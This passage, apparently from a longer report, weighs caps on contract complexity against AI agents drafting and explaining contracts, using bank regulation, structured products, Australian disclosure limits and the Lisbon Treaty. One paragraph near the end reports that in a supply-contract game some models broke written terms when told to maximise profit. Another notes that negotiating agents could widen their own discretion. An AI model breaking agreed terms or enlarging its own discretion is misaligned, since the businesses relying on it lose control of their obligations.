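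Carroll proved that no contract, however intricate, offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. The principal knows for certain only a minimum for the agent's earnings, and any guarantee for the principal must come from a straight-line relationship between the two sides' earnings. Replacing an intricate contract with the contract based on that line pays the agent at least as much for every result and leaves the guarantee at least as good. The best share to give the agent is the square root of the ratio of cost to average value, here √(25/100), or one half. Even the best bonus for a $150,000 season, about $86,600, guarantees the principal only about $13,400.

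This argument supports percentage shares, not simplicity in general. A fixed fee is even simpler but guarantees nothing, because the upstream town gets the money whether or not it clears the canal. If the principal can measure other relevant quantities, such as rainfall, the best contract may give each one a weight, but it is still a straight-line formula without conditions.

The result also assumes that the principal cannot charge the agent for a bad outcome, and it fails if the agent can gain too much from misbehaving, for instance by diverting all the water to its own fields. If there is no sluice, the downstream town gives up $24,000 a season for a guarantee it doesn't need. The guarantee is more attractive when the other side's AI agent will carry out the contract, since a capable system may find options that neither town considered.

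### How close do percentage shares come to the best contract?

Later work qualifies Carroll's result without making the contracts much more intricate. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that the principal can do better by choosing at random among several linear contracts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that this gain can be arbitrarily large, but every contract in the lottery should still be linear. A town council might find it hard to defend setting the upstream town's percentage at random.

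*Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) replaces the worst case with ordinary probabilities. The principal knows every possible action but not how costly effort is for this agent. If the principal knew that cost exactly, a linear contract could earn a tiny fraction of what the best contract earns, as in the earlier canal example. When the principal is uncertain enough about the cost, linear contracts earn at least a fixed fraction of the best result, however many actions there are.

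A fixed fraction may still fall far short of what the best contract would earn. The principal must also be uncertain about the costs of the agents worth hiring. If costs range from 1 to 100 but only agents with a cost very close to 1 are worth hiring, the principal effectively knows the cost already. The best contract also has a drawback, which is that it may need a separate option for almost every type of agent.

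### Rules fitted to too little data

Bank regulation provides some evidence from outside contract theory. In their speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without doing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. They argue that regulators should also use simple rules when they don't know the odds.

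Their main example is bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value, so if the average weight is 40%, the same bank reports 10%. If its models cut the average weight to 20%, it reports 20% without raising more capital. The first Basel agreement had 30 pages and five risk weights, while the documents for the third had 616 pages. The number of calculations for a large bank grew from single figures to several million.

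Haldane and Madouros compared the risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those banks' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

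The result reversed among roughly 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this group, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* studied 417 failures and found a less stark contrast. The leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

Small banks may simply have risks that are easier to model. But Haldane and Madouros offer another explanation, which should concern anyone designing a cap. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. A bank that must hold the same capital against a government bond and a speculative loan has a reason to prefer the loan. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well elsewhere partly because fewer banks were trying to satisfy it.

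A simple rule can be useful even if banks game it. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, find that a leverage requirement makes the banks it constrains take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than offsets this. Complex rules also encourage gaming, since a bank with thousands of risk weights has thousands of numbers to adjust. Haldane and Madouros recommended putting the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio on a more equal footing, and Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) defend using several rules that each target a different weakness.

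#### Thirty years of rainfall

The amount of data also matters. Haldane and Madouros fitted models to random samples of the American banks and tested them on the rest. With samples of 100 banks, a model using five indicators predicted failure worse than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. David Aikman and colleagues later reported that simple methods tend to do better when data are limited and extreme events are relatively common.

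The towns sharing a river could have the same problem. In the earlier example, they knew the best release for each rainfall band. Suppose they must now estimate it from 30 past seasons, and an estimate based on m seasons has an average squared error of 0.04/m. More bands leave fewer seasons for each estimate. With the same conversion to dollars as before, the expected losses are:

| Rainfall bands | Loss because bands are coarse | Loss from bad estimates | Total |
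|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $16,000 | $1,016,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $32,000 | $282,000 |
| 5 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 16 | $3,906 | $256,000 | $259,906 |
| 30 | $1,111 | $480,000 | $481,111 |

Five bands are best even though this calculation assigns no cost to drafting or reading. Sixteen bands are barely better than two. The towns would need 240 years of records to justify ten bands. An AI agent can find every existing rainfall record, and may learn something from similar rivers, but it can't create more years of records. If it would otherwise write 30 bands, a limit of five would save the towns about $360,000.

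### Complexity that pays the seller

Retail structured products are investments that pay according to a formula, usually based on a share index. A French bank sold one called Fixeo in 2010. An investor who put in €10,000 would receive:

- €11,200 after 18 months if the index was at or above its starting level, at which point the product ended;
- otherwise €12,400 after three years, if the index was then at or above its starting level;
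- €10,000 if it was lower but still at 60% or more of that level;
- €10,000 minus the percentage fall in the index if it was below 60%, so €5,000 after a fall of half.

The headline rate, or best-case yearly return, was 8%. The investor got no more than that even if the index doubled, and could lose everything if it collapsed.

Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, used software to count the features in the formulas of about 55,000 such products, sold in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. Fixeo had three features, and the average was 2.5. The headline rate was 0.29 percentage points higher for each additional feature. For 141 products, the researchers estimated the hidden markup, the gap between the price and what it cost the bank to provide the payout. For each additional feature, the markup was 0.34 points a year higher, or about €170 on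 a €10,000 investment held for five years. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity.

More complex products also earned less afterwards, by 0.40 or 0.58 percentage points a year for each additional feature (the paper gives both figures). Savings banks, which mainly serve low- and middle-income households, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. The final version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), also describes high headline rates within complex formulas.

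These are correlations, and an extra feature can help an investor by limiting losses. But Célérier and Vallée doubt that banks were mainly tailoring risk to their customers' needs. Tailoring would require savings-bank customers to have the most complicated needs, and it doesn't explain why complexity rose when interest rates were low and an 8% headline rate looked most attractive.

In August 2011 Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA, capped such formulas through a voluntary moratorium. Distributors agree not to sell households new structured products whose yield depends on more than three mechanisms. The products must also meet other tests, such as full transparency about costs. The regulator barred 46 products in 2014, according to Structured Retail Products' *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*. By 2019 the number had fallen to 10, out of 35 products with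 new features, Structured Retail Products later reported. Neither figure shows whether Belgian investors earned more. If the regulator counts mechanisms the way Célérier and Vallée count features, Fixeo would meet the three-mechanism limit.

### What if both sides have capable agents?

Célérier and Vallée estimated the markups by simulating how the index might move, with software that banks also use. A buyer's AI agent could run a similar simulation and report that a product priced at €10,000 is worth €9,600. If most buyers had such an agent, banks would find it much harder to hide a markup in a formula, and a complexity cap would have less of this harm to prevent.

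Some of the seller's advantage would remain. A mill knows how often its lorries break down, so it can offer the bakery a lower price in return for a clause excusing breakdowns. The bakery's agent can fully understand that clause and still misprice it. The mill might also use a stronger model, or the bakery's agent might come from a platform that earns a commission on the sale. An owner who tells an agent to find the highest headline rate may end up with Fixeo because the agent followed that instruction.

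Complexity can also carry useful information. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) models company managers who write for investors of differing sophistication and may use complexity either to obscure or to inform. Two AI agents that can both process the detail should have more opportunities to use complexity to inform. We don't know whether they would, because none of these studies observed negotiations between AI agents.

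### Clauses that interfere with each other

The catering contract that accidentally promised a free pizza had only three optional terms, and a merger agreement has far more places for such errors. Jennejohn (2018), in *The Architecture of Contract Innovation*, mapped the connections between provisions in 30 agreements drafted by three New York law firms. The method comes from engineering, where a grid can record which parts of a car's cooling system connect. Jennejohn's grids listed every provision along both sides and marked where one provision referred to another or used a term defined elsewhere.

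Jennejohn found dense connections across the agreements, rather than the separate clusters of marks that modular agreements would produce. Changing one term can therefore require changes to several others, whereas in a modular agreement a lawyer could change the tax provisions without touching the rest. A court that interprets one clause may also have to follow its links through the whole document. Law firms seem to cope by using teams of specialists who know how the parts fit together. The study is preliminary, and it counts only explicit references, so it would miss interactions between clauses that don't mention each other, such as the two that caused the free pizza.

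The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of clauses. Ten clauses make 45 pairs, while the bakery's two hundred make 19,900. Suppose one pair in a thousand conflicts, and each conflict costs the bakery $50 on average. The conflicts would then cost $995, almost as much as the $1,000 the clauses are worth. With a hundred clauses, the bakery would gain $500 and lose about $250, so a cap of one hundred would leave it better off.

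A modular contract avoids much of this. Twenty self-contained groups of ten clauses have only 900 pairs that could conflict. An AI agent could also check every pair before anybody signs, although no lawyer would do that for a flour contract. Problems that appear only when three clauses apply at once are harder to check for, because two hundred clauses make more than 1.3 million combinations of three.

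### Where a cap costs little

Suppose the bakery asks a café to sell its bread. The bakery's owner can't list everything the café might do that affects sales, but can count the sales. A percentage of sales suits this deal, so a limit on conditions does very little harm if it allows percentages. A limit can even help when agents fit many conditions to a few years of data, or when the side that drafted the formula knows far more about its value than the other side does.

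A cap is hardest to justify for the two hundred mishap clauses if insurers have decades of data on each mishap, both agents can see that data, and the clauses don't affect one another. A limit of four clauses would then lose nearly all of the full set's value, though it would save the owner hours of reading.

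## Does a cap remove complexity or move it elsewhere?

If a law limited the bakery's flour contract to four conditions, the two hundred mishaps could still happen, and somebody would still have to decide who pays for each one. The bakery and the mill could decide that in another document, or wait until a mishap occurs.

| Where the complexity goes | Example from the flour contract |
|---|---|
| Annex | "Annex B sets the prices", followed by 30 pages of tables |
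| Incorporation by reference | "Delivery follows the haulier's current terms" |
| Definition | "Late" has a special meaning, with four exceptions |
| Technical standard | The flour must meet a milling association's 60-page specification |
| Side agreement | A separate letter lets the mill substitute cheaper grain |
| Software | The price is whatever the mill's pricing program calculates |
| Delegated committee | One person from each side sets the price in a drought |
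| Vague wording | The mill may charge "a reasonable supplement" |
| Later renegotiation | The parties will agree on a new price if wheat passes $9 |

Annexes, definitions, standards and side letters exist when the owner signs, so a determined owner could ask for them and read them. The owner cannot read the committee's decision or the renegotiated price before signing because they come later. With software, the owner could inspect the pricing program before signing but would still not know what it will charge in November.

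Whether a cap detects complexity that drafters have moved depends on what the cap counts. Florida's insurance law, for example, leaves defined words out of the readability score, so a drafter can put the hardest part of a policy into its definitions without worsening the score.

### When another document becomes part of the agreement

Courts don't require anybody to have read a document for a contract to incorporate it by reference. In *Shaw v. Regents* (1997), a California appeals court set out a typical American test. The reference must be clear and unequivocal, it must be pointed out to the other party, who must consent to it, and both sides must know the document's terms or be able to get them easily.

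English courts ask whether the party relying on the terms took reasonable steps to bring them to the other party's attention before or when they made the contract. Unusually harsh terms must be more prominent. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1988), an advertising agency ordered 47 photographic transparencies and returned them two weeks late. The delivery note set a holding fee of £5 a day for each transparency, and the picture library billed the agency £3,783.50 including tax. The Court of Appeal held that the library had not done enough to draw attention to a term this harsh, and allowed it a much smaller, reasonable fee.

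A link to the haulier's terms would probably pass both tests if the terms were ordinary. AI agents make the tests easier to pass because they can retrieve a thousand pages in seconds, so almost everything is "easily available" to them. It is less clear whether pointing out a term to the bakery's agent would count as telling the owner. If it does, the *Interfoto* rule will protect the owner only when the agent passes the warning on.

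### Australia's eight-page limit

Australia has tried a page limit with incorporation by reference on a large scale for superannuation, the country's workplace retirement savings. Funds must give new members a product disclosure statement (PDS). In Knight's *Simpler super regulations mean better communication* (2007), Peter Promnitz, the chief executive of Mercer Wealth Solutions, complained that these statements could be up to 100 pages long. When the government introduced a shorter statement in 2010, Super Review's *ASFA welcomes short form PDS regulations* quoted the head of an industry association as saying members could look forward to "an eight-page PDS rather than 80". All the products covered had to comply by 22 June 2012, according to the Assistant Treasurer's *Explanatory Statement Select Legislative Instrument 2011 No. 274* (2011).

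The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, explains the current rules in *Product Disclosure Statements* (2025). Statements for superannuation and simple investment funds can be at most eight A4 pages long, and those for standard margin loans, which people use to buy investments, at most four. The type must be at least nine points, except for a few details such as the issuer's address. The sections have fixed numbers and titles.

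A fund may incorporate further material into its statement if the material is written, dated and publicly available, and clients can get it reasonably easily and quickly. The statement legally includes everything it incorporates, so the fund is liable for a misleading sentence in either the short document or the incorporated material. This removes one reason to hide things in the longer documents.

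#### Did the total shrink?

The *Product Disclosure Statements* web page of AustralianSuper, the country's largest fund, lists guides to fees, investments, insurance, tax and tax file numbers as part of the fund's statements. The *Investment Guide* (2025) has at least 36 pages, and the insurance guide had at least 41 in AustralianSuper's 2022 edition. With the eight-page main document, that makes about 85 pages, not counting the guides to fees and tax.

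The figure of 80 was a slogan rather than a measured average, and the guides may be easier to use than the documents they replaced. But at this fund, the total seems about as long as the statements the reform was supposed to abolish.

Some of the text is now harder to piece together. Australian Retirement Trust's *Product Disclosure Statement for Accumulation Account* calls itself a summary and makes three guides and a web page part of the statement. In October 2025 the fund corrected one of the guides with the six-page *Important update Super Savings Accumulation Guide*, which, among other things, changed the minimum balance for splitting an account under family law from $5,000 to $10,000. A divorcing member who reads the statement and page 48 of the guide will find the wrong figure unless they also read the update. The *Product Disclosure Statement* from CSC, another Australian fund, similarly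 warns that an update on fees supersedes parts of the other documents.

Incorporated text can also change while the short document stays the same. AustralianSuper's investment guide is dated 23 October 2025 but forms part of statements dated 1 August.

The page limits have two further gaps. Under an instrument from ASIC (2025), they apply to an electronic statement only to the extent that it can be printed, so an interactive calculator would presumably not count. ASIC also lets hedge funds, multifunds and superannuation platforms, which offer members a wide choice of investments, opt out of the limits until October 2027. ASIC's *Shorter PDSs* (2013) describes its definition of a hedge fund as aimed at more complex schemes that expose investors to greater risks. The limits therefore apply to the simpler products, and investors in the most complicated ones may still receive a long document.

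#### Who reads the guides?

Probably few members read the long documents. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators (ASIC and AFM), found that many Australians never open long disclosure documents about financial products, and that those who do skip large parts. But journalists, competitors and financial advisers use these documents to compare products, and customers can consult them in a dispute.

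Most of the investment guide doesn't affect a member who doesn't choose an investment option, because AustralianSuper puts that person's savings into its Balanced option, but the insurance guide is different. ASIC lists a compulsory warning that eligibility conditions and exclusions may affect a person's entitlement to optional insurance, and that people should read them before deciding whether the insurance is appropriate. Lawmakers require this warning because the eight pages don't contain everything that decides a claim.

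It is also unclear whether members make better choices. ASIC and AFM describe an experiment in which 384 Dutch investors chose among three bonds, one of which was at least as good as the others in every respect. Of those who saw a three-page key information document, 34% put all their money into the best bond, compared with 24% of those who saw a four-page summary prospectus and 31% of those who saw both. Adding the prospectus to the key information document brought no visible benefit, even though the two together were only seven pages long. In the Australian home insurance experiment, 41% of people with the two-page fact sheet chose the best policy, and they did no better than people with the full statement.

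Neither experiment tested the eight-page superannuation statement, but both suggest that its main benefit is saving time. That saving is useful because members who would never read 80 pages may read eight.

### American fund reports: a closed list instead of a page limit

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed the rules for the reports that mutual funds and exchange-traded funds send their shareholders twice a year, which could exceed 100 pages. Since July 2024, funds have had to send a concise version, usually three or four pages long, that shows the fund's expenses on a $10,000 investment, a summary of its holdings and, once a year, its performance.

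The SEC listed what the report may contain but set no page limit. A fund can't meet the content requirements by referring to another document. The full financial statements and complete list of holdings go into a regulatory filing and onto a website, and the fund must send them free to anyone who asks.

The total amount of text has probably not fallen, because the financial statements still exist and a fund now has to write a separate short report for each class of shares. But each investor receives only the report for their own class. The rest is better suited to analysts, data companies and regulators, who can use it better than most shareholders can.

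Few people need to know a fund's smaller holdings before deciding whether to keep their shares, so the case for moving text is stronger here than it is for insurance exclusions. The stakes are also lower, because shareholders don't have to approve the report. Still, in the Harvard experiment on shorter fund documents, people decided faster but didn't make better choices, and the same may be true here.

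### A constitution turned into amendments

The European Union's Constitutional Treaty would have replaced the main existing treaties with a single text of 448 articles. French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, and Dutch voters did so three days later. Governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007.

The Lisbon Treaty has seven articles, but two of them make hundreds of changes to older treaties. A flour contract in the same style would read: "In clause 4, replace 'nine' with 'eleven'. Delete clause 7(2)." Those sentences are short and contain no jargon, but a reader can't understand their effect without the old contract.

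As amended by the Lisbon Treaty, the EU's two main treaties have 55 and 358 articles, or 413 together. The Constitutional Treaty had 448, but that included the 54 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Lisbon Treaty left the charter outside the treaties and gave it the same legal value through a single reference. Counting the charter's articles brings the total to 467. Articles vary in length, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the law became shorter.

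Governments changed the treaty's form to avoid a document that looked like a constitution, partly because such a document would increase the pressure for referendums. No complexity cap caused the change. Giuliano Amato, a vice-chairman of the convention that drafted the Constitutional Treaty, said in 2007 that EU leaders had decided the new text should be unreadable so that people would not see it as constitutional. The new form also helped change who approved the text. France and the Netherlands ratified the Lisbon Treaty through their parliaments, and only Ireland held a referendum.

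#### Irish voters who did not understand it

Irish voters rejected the treaty on 12 June 2008, with 53.4% against. The EU had published the official combined text of the amended treaties in its *Official Journal* only about five weeks earlier.

In a Eurobarometer survey of 2,000 people in the days after the vote, 22% of No voters said they had voted that way because they didn't know enough about the treaty, the most common reason given. About half of the people who hadn't voted said they had not fully understood the issues. Later that summer, the research firm Millward Brown IMS questioned voters for the Irish government and found that 42% of No voters cited a lack of knowledge, information or understanding, a broader category than the one in the Eurobarometer survey.

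These reasons are self-reported, and "I didn't understand it" may be easier to tell an interviewer than a more personal objection. Some No campaigners had also used the slogan "If you don't know, vote No". But refusing a text you can't follow is a sensible way to use a veto, and it gives voters more protection than most software buyers get from an accept button.

Ireland voted again in October 2009 and approved the treaty with 67% in favour, although the text had not changed. Governments had added separate guarantees on subjects including tax, neutrality and abortion, and had promised that each country would keep a member of the European Commission. Voters therefore had one more document to consider. Ireland had also fallen into a deep recession, so the result doesn't show that people now understood the treaty.

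French and Dutch voters were worse off because they no longer had a vote on the treaty. Legislators had staff who could work through the amendments, so the treaty may have had a more expert reading than it would have had in a referendum. That is a reasonable argument for parliamentary approval, but it does not justify writing a text that voters cannot understand on its own.

### Moving text when it rarely matters

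Putting detail in a second document can help the approver if that detail seldom changes the decision. Suppose an annex to the flour contract takes the owner an hour to read. If the annex has a one in 50 chance of containing a term the owner would reject, and rejecting it would save $500, reading the annex is worth $10 on average, and most owners should skip it. If the chance is one in five, the hour is worth $100 and the term probably belongs in the main text.

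The chance isn't fixed, however, because the drafter chooses what to move. A mill that wants to hide a $500 charge will put it in the annex because owners usually skip annexes. Moving the full list of a fund's holdings is fairly safe, since the fund gains little from hiding it. An insurer has a much stronger motive to move an exclusion.

Australia's general rules on disclosure statements limit this choice. ASIC lists information that a fund can't move into another document, including summaries of the main features and risks, the fees with worked examples, and any cooling-off period. A similar list would make the bakery's approval safer, even if the annex stayed just as long.

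### Deciding later instead of now

A drafter who has used up the permitted conditions can replace the rest with one vague word. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of these two approaches. A rule settles most of what the law requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard leaves much of that until afterwards, when a judge decides, for example, whether somebody drove at a reasonable speed. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

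Suppose a detailed pricing rule costs the bakery and the mill $2,000 to write and $10 to apply each time. The vague phrase "a reasonable supplement" costs $100 to write, but the parties spend $200 working out what it means each time they use it. The two cost the same if the situation arises ten times, so the vague phrase is cheaper for a mishap that will probably never happen.

If an AI agent can draft the pricing rule for $5, the rule is cheaper than a standard from the start. A cap on conditions pushes the parties back towards standards. That makes sense if the owner's reading time matters more than the money a rule would save, but otherwise it wastes that saving.

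Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how complex it is, because a standard can be as complex in use as a detailed rule. An arbitrator deciding on "a reasonable supplement" might consider wheat prices, energy bills, the weather, what other mills charge and what the bakery paid last year. The contract would contain the word "reasonable" instead of perhaps thirty conditions, and the bakery would learn how the arbitrator weighed these factors only after the dispute.

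#### Why people choose vague terms

Parties can have reasons to use vague wording other than getting around a limit. In *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, Gennaioli and Ponzetto (2017) model a principal and an agent who can include vague clauses in their contract, though a biased judge may interpret them and a litigant may twist them. In the model, the best contract is vague even when courts are very imperfect. A clause such as "best efforts" lets a court use evidence about the agent's performance that the parties could not describe precisely in advance.

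In the same model, vague clauses become safer as courts interpret them, because each dispute adds a precedent that helps later parties predict what the words will mean. Sophisticated parties use these clauses first, and others follow once there are enough precedents.

The bakery might wait a long time for that benefit. Few people litigate over a $50 supplement, and if an AI agent invents new wording for every contract, courts have little chance to settle what the wording means. A cap that pushed small businesses towards open terms would expose them to uncertainty that large companies with lawyers can bear more easily.

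### A limit on clauses and a gap in the contract

*Contracts versus Communication* (Blume, Deimen and Inoue, 2021) models almost exactly the conditions a cap creates. One party can write only a fixed number of clauses and may leave some situations out. When one of those situations arises, the parties have to rely on messages that nobody can enforce.

Their model fits the two towns on the river. The steps are as follows:

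1. The downstream town writes an agreement. Each clause names a range of future water needs and the release that the upstream town must make for any need in that range.
2. Summer comes, and the downstream town learns how much water its fields need. The upstream town can't see this.
3. If a clause covers the need, the upstream town must release the stated amount. A court can later check that it did.
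4. If no clause covers it, the downstream town can send a message, and the upstream town releases whatever it prefers.

Suppose the need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The upstream town would like to release that amount, while the downstream town always wants 0.33 more. Without a contract, the upstream town would know that the downstream town was exaggerating, so it would ignore any message and release 0.5.

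Blume and colleagues show that if the downstream town may write only one clause, the clause should cover only needs from about 0.16 to 0.84. Lower and higher needs should be left uncovered, even though the town could cover every need with a release of 0.83.

The gap works because the clause covers the needs in the middle, where the downstream town would be tempted to exaggerate. That leaves the town only two useful things to report, a very low need or a very high one. The upstream town releases about 0.08 if the reported need is very low and about 0.92 if it is very high. A downstream town with a need of 0.1 would like 0.43, so it tells the truth, because that leaves it 0.35 short while lying would bring it 0.49 too much.

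If a squared error of 1 costs the downstream town $12 million, as in the earlier river example, its average losses are:

| Agreement | Average loss | Seasons in which upstream decides |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses | $2,333,000 | 100% |
| One clause for every need | $1,000,000 | 0% |
| One clause for the middle, messages at both ends | $749,000 | 31% |
| Two clauses that together cover every need | $250,000 | 0% |

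Under a one-clause limit, leaving a gap is a good choice and saves $251,000. But cutting the limit from two clauses to one still costs the downstream town $499,000 a season. It also transfers control of the dam to the upstream town in nearly a third of seasons, and in those seasons the release averages 0.33 less than the downstream town wants.

Blume and colleagues find that the best contract always uses every clause available. As the limit on clauses rises, clauses replace messages. As the two sides' interests move closer together, messages replace clauses, because the party with discretion will do roughly what the other wants anyway. In this version of the model, the gap disappears once the number of clauses reaches 1/(2b), where b is the size of the disagreement. That takes two clauses when b is one third and three when b is one sixth.

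By this reasoning, a cap does less damage when whoever fills the gaps has nearly the same interests as the approver. A family business could let its own agent fill many of the gaps, but the bakery should be more careful about what it leaves to the mill's agent.

The model assumes that the contract's writer knows how large the disagreement is and that a court can't use the later messages. The second assumption may not hold for AI agents, which can keep complete records of what they tell each other, so a court might be able to enforce some of those messages. The model also assumes that the party writing the contract chooses its gaps, so if the mill's agent writes the flour contract, it will leave gaps where they suit the mill.

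People do leave such gaps in practice. Blume and colleagues cite a study of air force engine purchases in which Crocker and Reynolds found that the parties had deliberately left agreements incomplete because foreseeing and describing every situation was too expensive.

### Who fills the gaps?

Courts have default rules for many of them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, the parties can make a binding contract without settling the price. The price is then a reasonable one at the time of delivery. If the contract lets the mill set the price, the mill must do so in good faith.

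These rules give the bakery some protection, but using them takes time and money. In most small disputes, the party that acts first decides the outcome in practice. If the mill won't deliver until the bakery pays a supplement, an owner with empty shelves will usually pay.

A committee is quicker than a court, and its power depends on who appoints it. If the river agreement gives each town one seat and requires both to agree, either can block a release in a drought. The upstream town loses little by blocking, because the water stays in its reservoir until the committee decides. The agreement could describe this arrangement in two lines that any voter would understand, without mentioning that a deadlock benefits the upstream town.

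#### When AI agents fill them

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, imagine contracts in which the parties agree on a general aim and software turns it into a specific instruction when one is needed. The bakery and the mill might agree to share increases in the cost of wheat equally, and a program would calculate the price every Monday from the latest data.

The owner would approve one sentence, and the mill would still receive an exact figure each week. Such a contract avoids much of the cost of both standards and rules, because it is a standard when the parties sign it and a rule when they perform it. It could also use information that nobody had in January, which even two hundred clauses could not.

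The one sentence the bakery's owner approves doesn't determine the price by itself. Somebody has to decide which wheat prices the program uses, whether "cost" includes storage, and what happens if the data are wrong. A mill that controls those settings can change the bakery's bill without changing a word of the agreement. The owner can test the program on last year's prices before signing, but not on events that have never happened.

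*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes a different difficulty: a short instruction relies on a great deal that nobody writes down. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows what other people would think of breaking it, and courts can read such expectations into a contract. A robot rewarded for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to learn and apply those unwritten terms.

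Language models have since learned a lot about what people expect. An agent today would probably know that the mill shouldn't leave flour outside in the rain, even if the contract didn't mention it. But the agent might not follow that norm. In the supply-contract game, some models often broke even written terms when told to maximise profit. If an agent will break a promise to pay an exact amount, an owner has little reason to trust it to honour a vague term like "reasonable".

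Agents that negotiate an agreement and later fill its gaps also have a conflict of interest. They can meet a cap by leaving more to their own discretion. They need no hidden motive to do this, because "the agents will settle any other matter fairly" is the shortest way to deal with 196 mishaps.

### Less text, less control

Suppose the bakery's owner can choose between two contracts for weekly deliveries. One has two hundred clauses that the owner will never read, but they keep the price of each delivery between $800 and $850, so the yearly bill cannot exceed $44,200. The other reads, "The mill's agent will set a fair price each week."

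Almost any complexity cap would allow the short contract and forbid the long one. The owner would understand every word of the short contract, but if the mill charged $900, the owner would have to argue that the charge was unfair. Under the long contract, the owner's agent could find the relevant clause and refuse to pay the extra $50. A court will enforce that clause even if the owner never read it.

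A long contract protects the owner only if its clauses are good. If the mill's agent wrote all two hundred clauses, they may fix the price at $850 in every likely situation. The owner would then have precise obligations but little control, like the software shoppers who accepted licences they never opened. A vague price term might even be better then, because a court could refuse to treat $850 as fair.

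The owner's understanding is therefore a poor measure of the owner's control. Someone who approves a short contract may understand that they are handing over a decision without knowing what the other side will decide. To judge that risk, they need to know who will decide, how far that party's interests differ from their own, and the most the decision could cost them. Adding the five words "but never more than $850" to the short contract would set that maximum. The mill's agent has no reason to offer this limit if the law restricts only the length of the text.

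## Could AI explanation make a cap unnecessary?

The bakery's owner won't read two hundred clauses, but an AI system can read them in seconds and answer questions about them. If its answers are reliable, the contract can have as many conditions as are worth drafting, and the owner needs to read only the explanation. A complexity cap would then exclude useful conditions for very little benefit.

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) sets out this idea for consumer contracts. Its "smart readers" are tools that can simplify legal language, tailor explanations to the reader, interpret terms, and rank contracts by quality. A ranking could help even an owner who reads no explanation, by showing that a mill's terms are worse than the industry average. According to Elvy's review in Jotwell, Arbel and Becher think smart readers could make firms compete on contract terms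 even without wide adoption. That would still require many more informed buyers than the two in a thousand who opened software licences.

*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, a Regulatory Review essay by the same two authors, gives an example from GPT-3, an early language model. Californian law governs a tablet's licence, except for "a consumer based in the United Kingdom". GPT-3's explanation was that if you live in the UK, the law of your country applies instead.

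GPT-3's version is much easier to read, but its omissions matter more to some readers than to others. A British baker who buys the tablet for the business is probably not a consumer, so Californian law would apply after all. GPT-3 also left out the licence's exclusion of a UN convention on sales, which would matter to hardly any tablet buyer.

### How accurate are the explanations?

The following year, Arbel and Becher tested newer models in *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (2023). They report that the models shortened contracts by 66.9% and saved nearly 15 minutes of reading without losing much essential information. (The abstract of another draft, in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses of consumers using smart readers*, gives 49%.) The models sometimes misused legal terms or gave misleading or wrong information. Arbel and Becher concluded that the models could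 not replace a lawyer but could help with everyday transactions for which nobody would hire one.

An automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2024), lists some of the errors. A simplified arbitration clause from the *Wall Street Journal* omitted the customer's right to complain to government agencies. A simplified Netflix clause ruled out refunds, although the original did so only as far as the law allowed. Reading difficulty fell by an average of just 1.47 school grades, and some models made contracts harder to read. Only the best model reached the fifth-grade level that the abstract mentions. The summary also credits the study to Arbel but not Becher, which nobody could detect without looking at the original.

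Those models are now several generations old. Later tests mostly measure narrower skills than explaining a whole contract:

- **Finding a clause.** *ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on 41 kinds of legal risk and counts how often each wrongly answers that the contract has no related clause. This may be the worst mistake for an approver. A garbled explanation can prompt another question, but an owner who hears that there is no cancellation fee will probably stop asking.
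- **Spotting risks.** *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model trained on Japanese law. Given a clause from the other side, it had to list the risks for its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. A stronger model graded the answers against three to six points from official commentary. On 93 clauses held back from training, the small model covered only 24% of the points.
- **Predicting a missing term.** *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a contract term and asked people and models to work out what it was. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%. In a scenario about an artist, the public managed 32%, when guessing would give about 25%, while the leading models exceeded 90%.

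The 24% score is poor, but it comes from a small specialised model, and a sensible answer could raise points that the commentary didn't. The same model scored 83% when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that a model can be fairly good at writing contracts but weak at advising on someone else's.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) scored 8,956 clauses from four lightweight models and found that many looked professional but were ambiguous, incomplete or possibly unenforceable. An AI explanation could also look professional while being ambiguous or incomplete, and an owner would be even less likely to notice.

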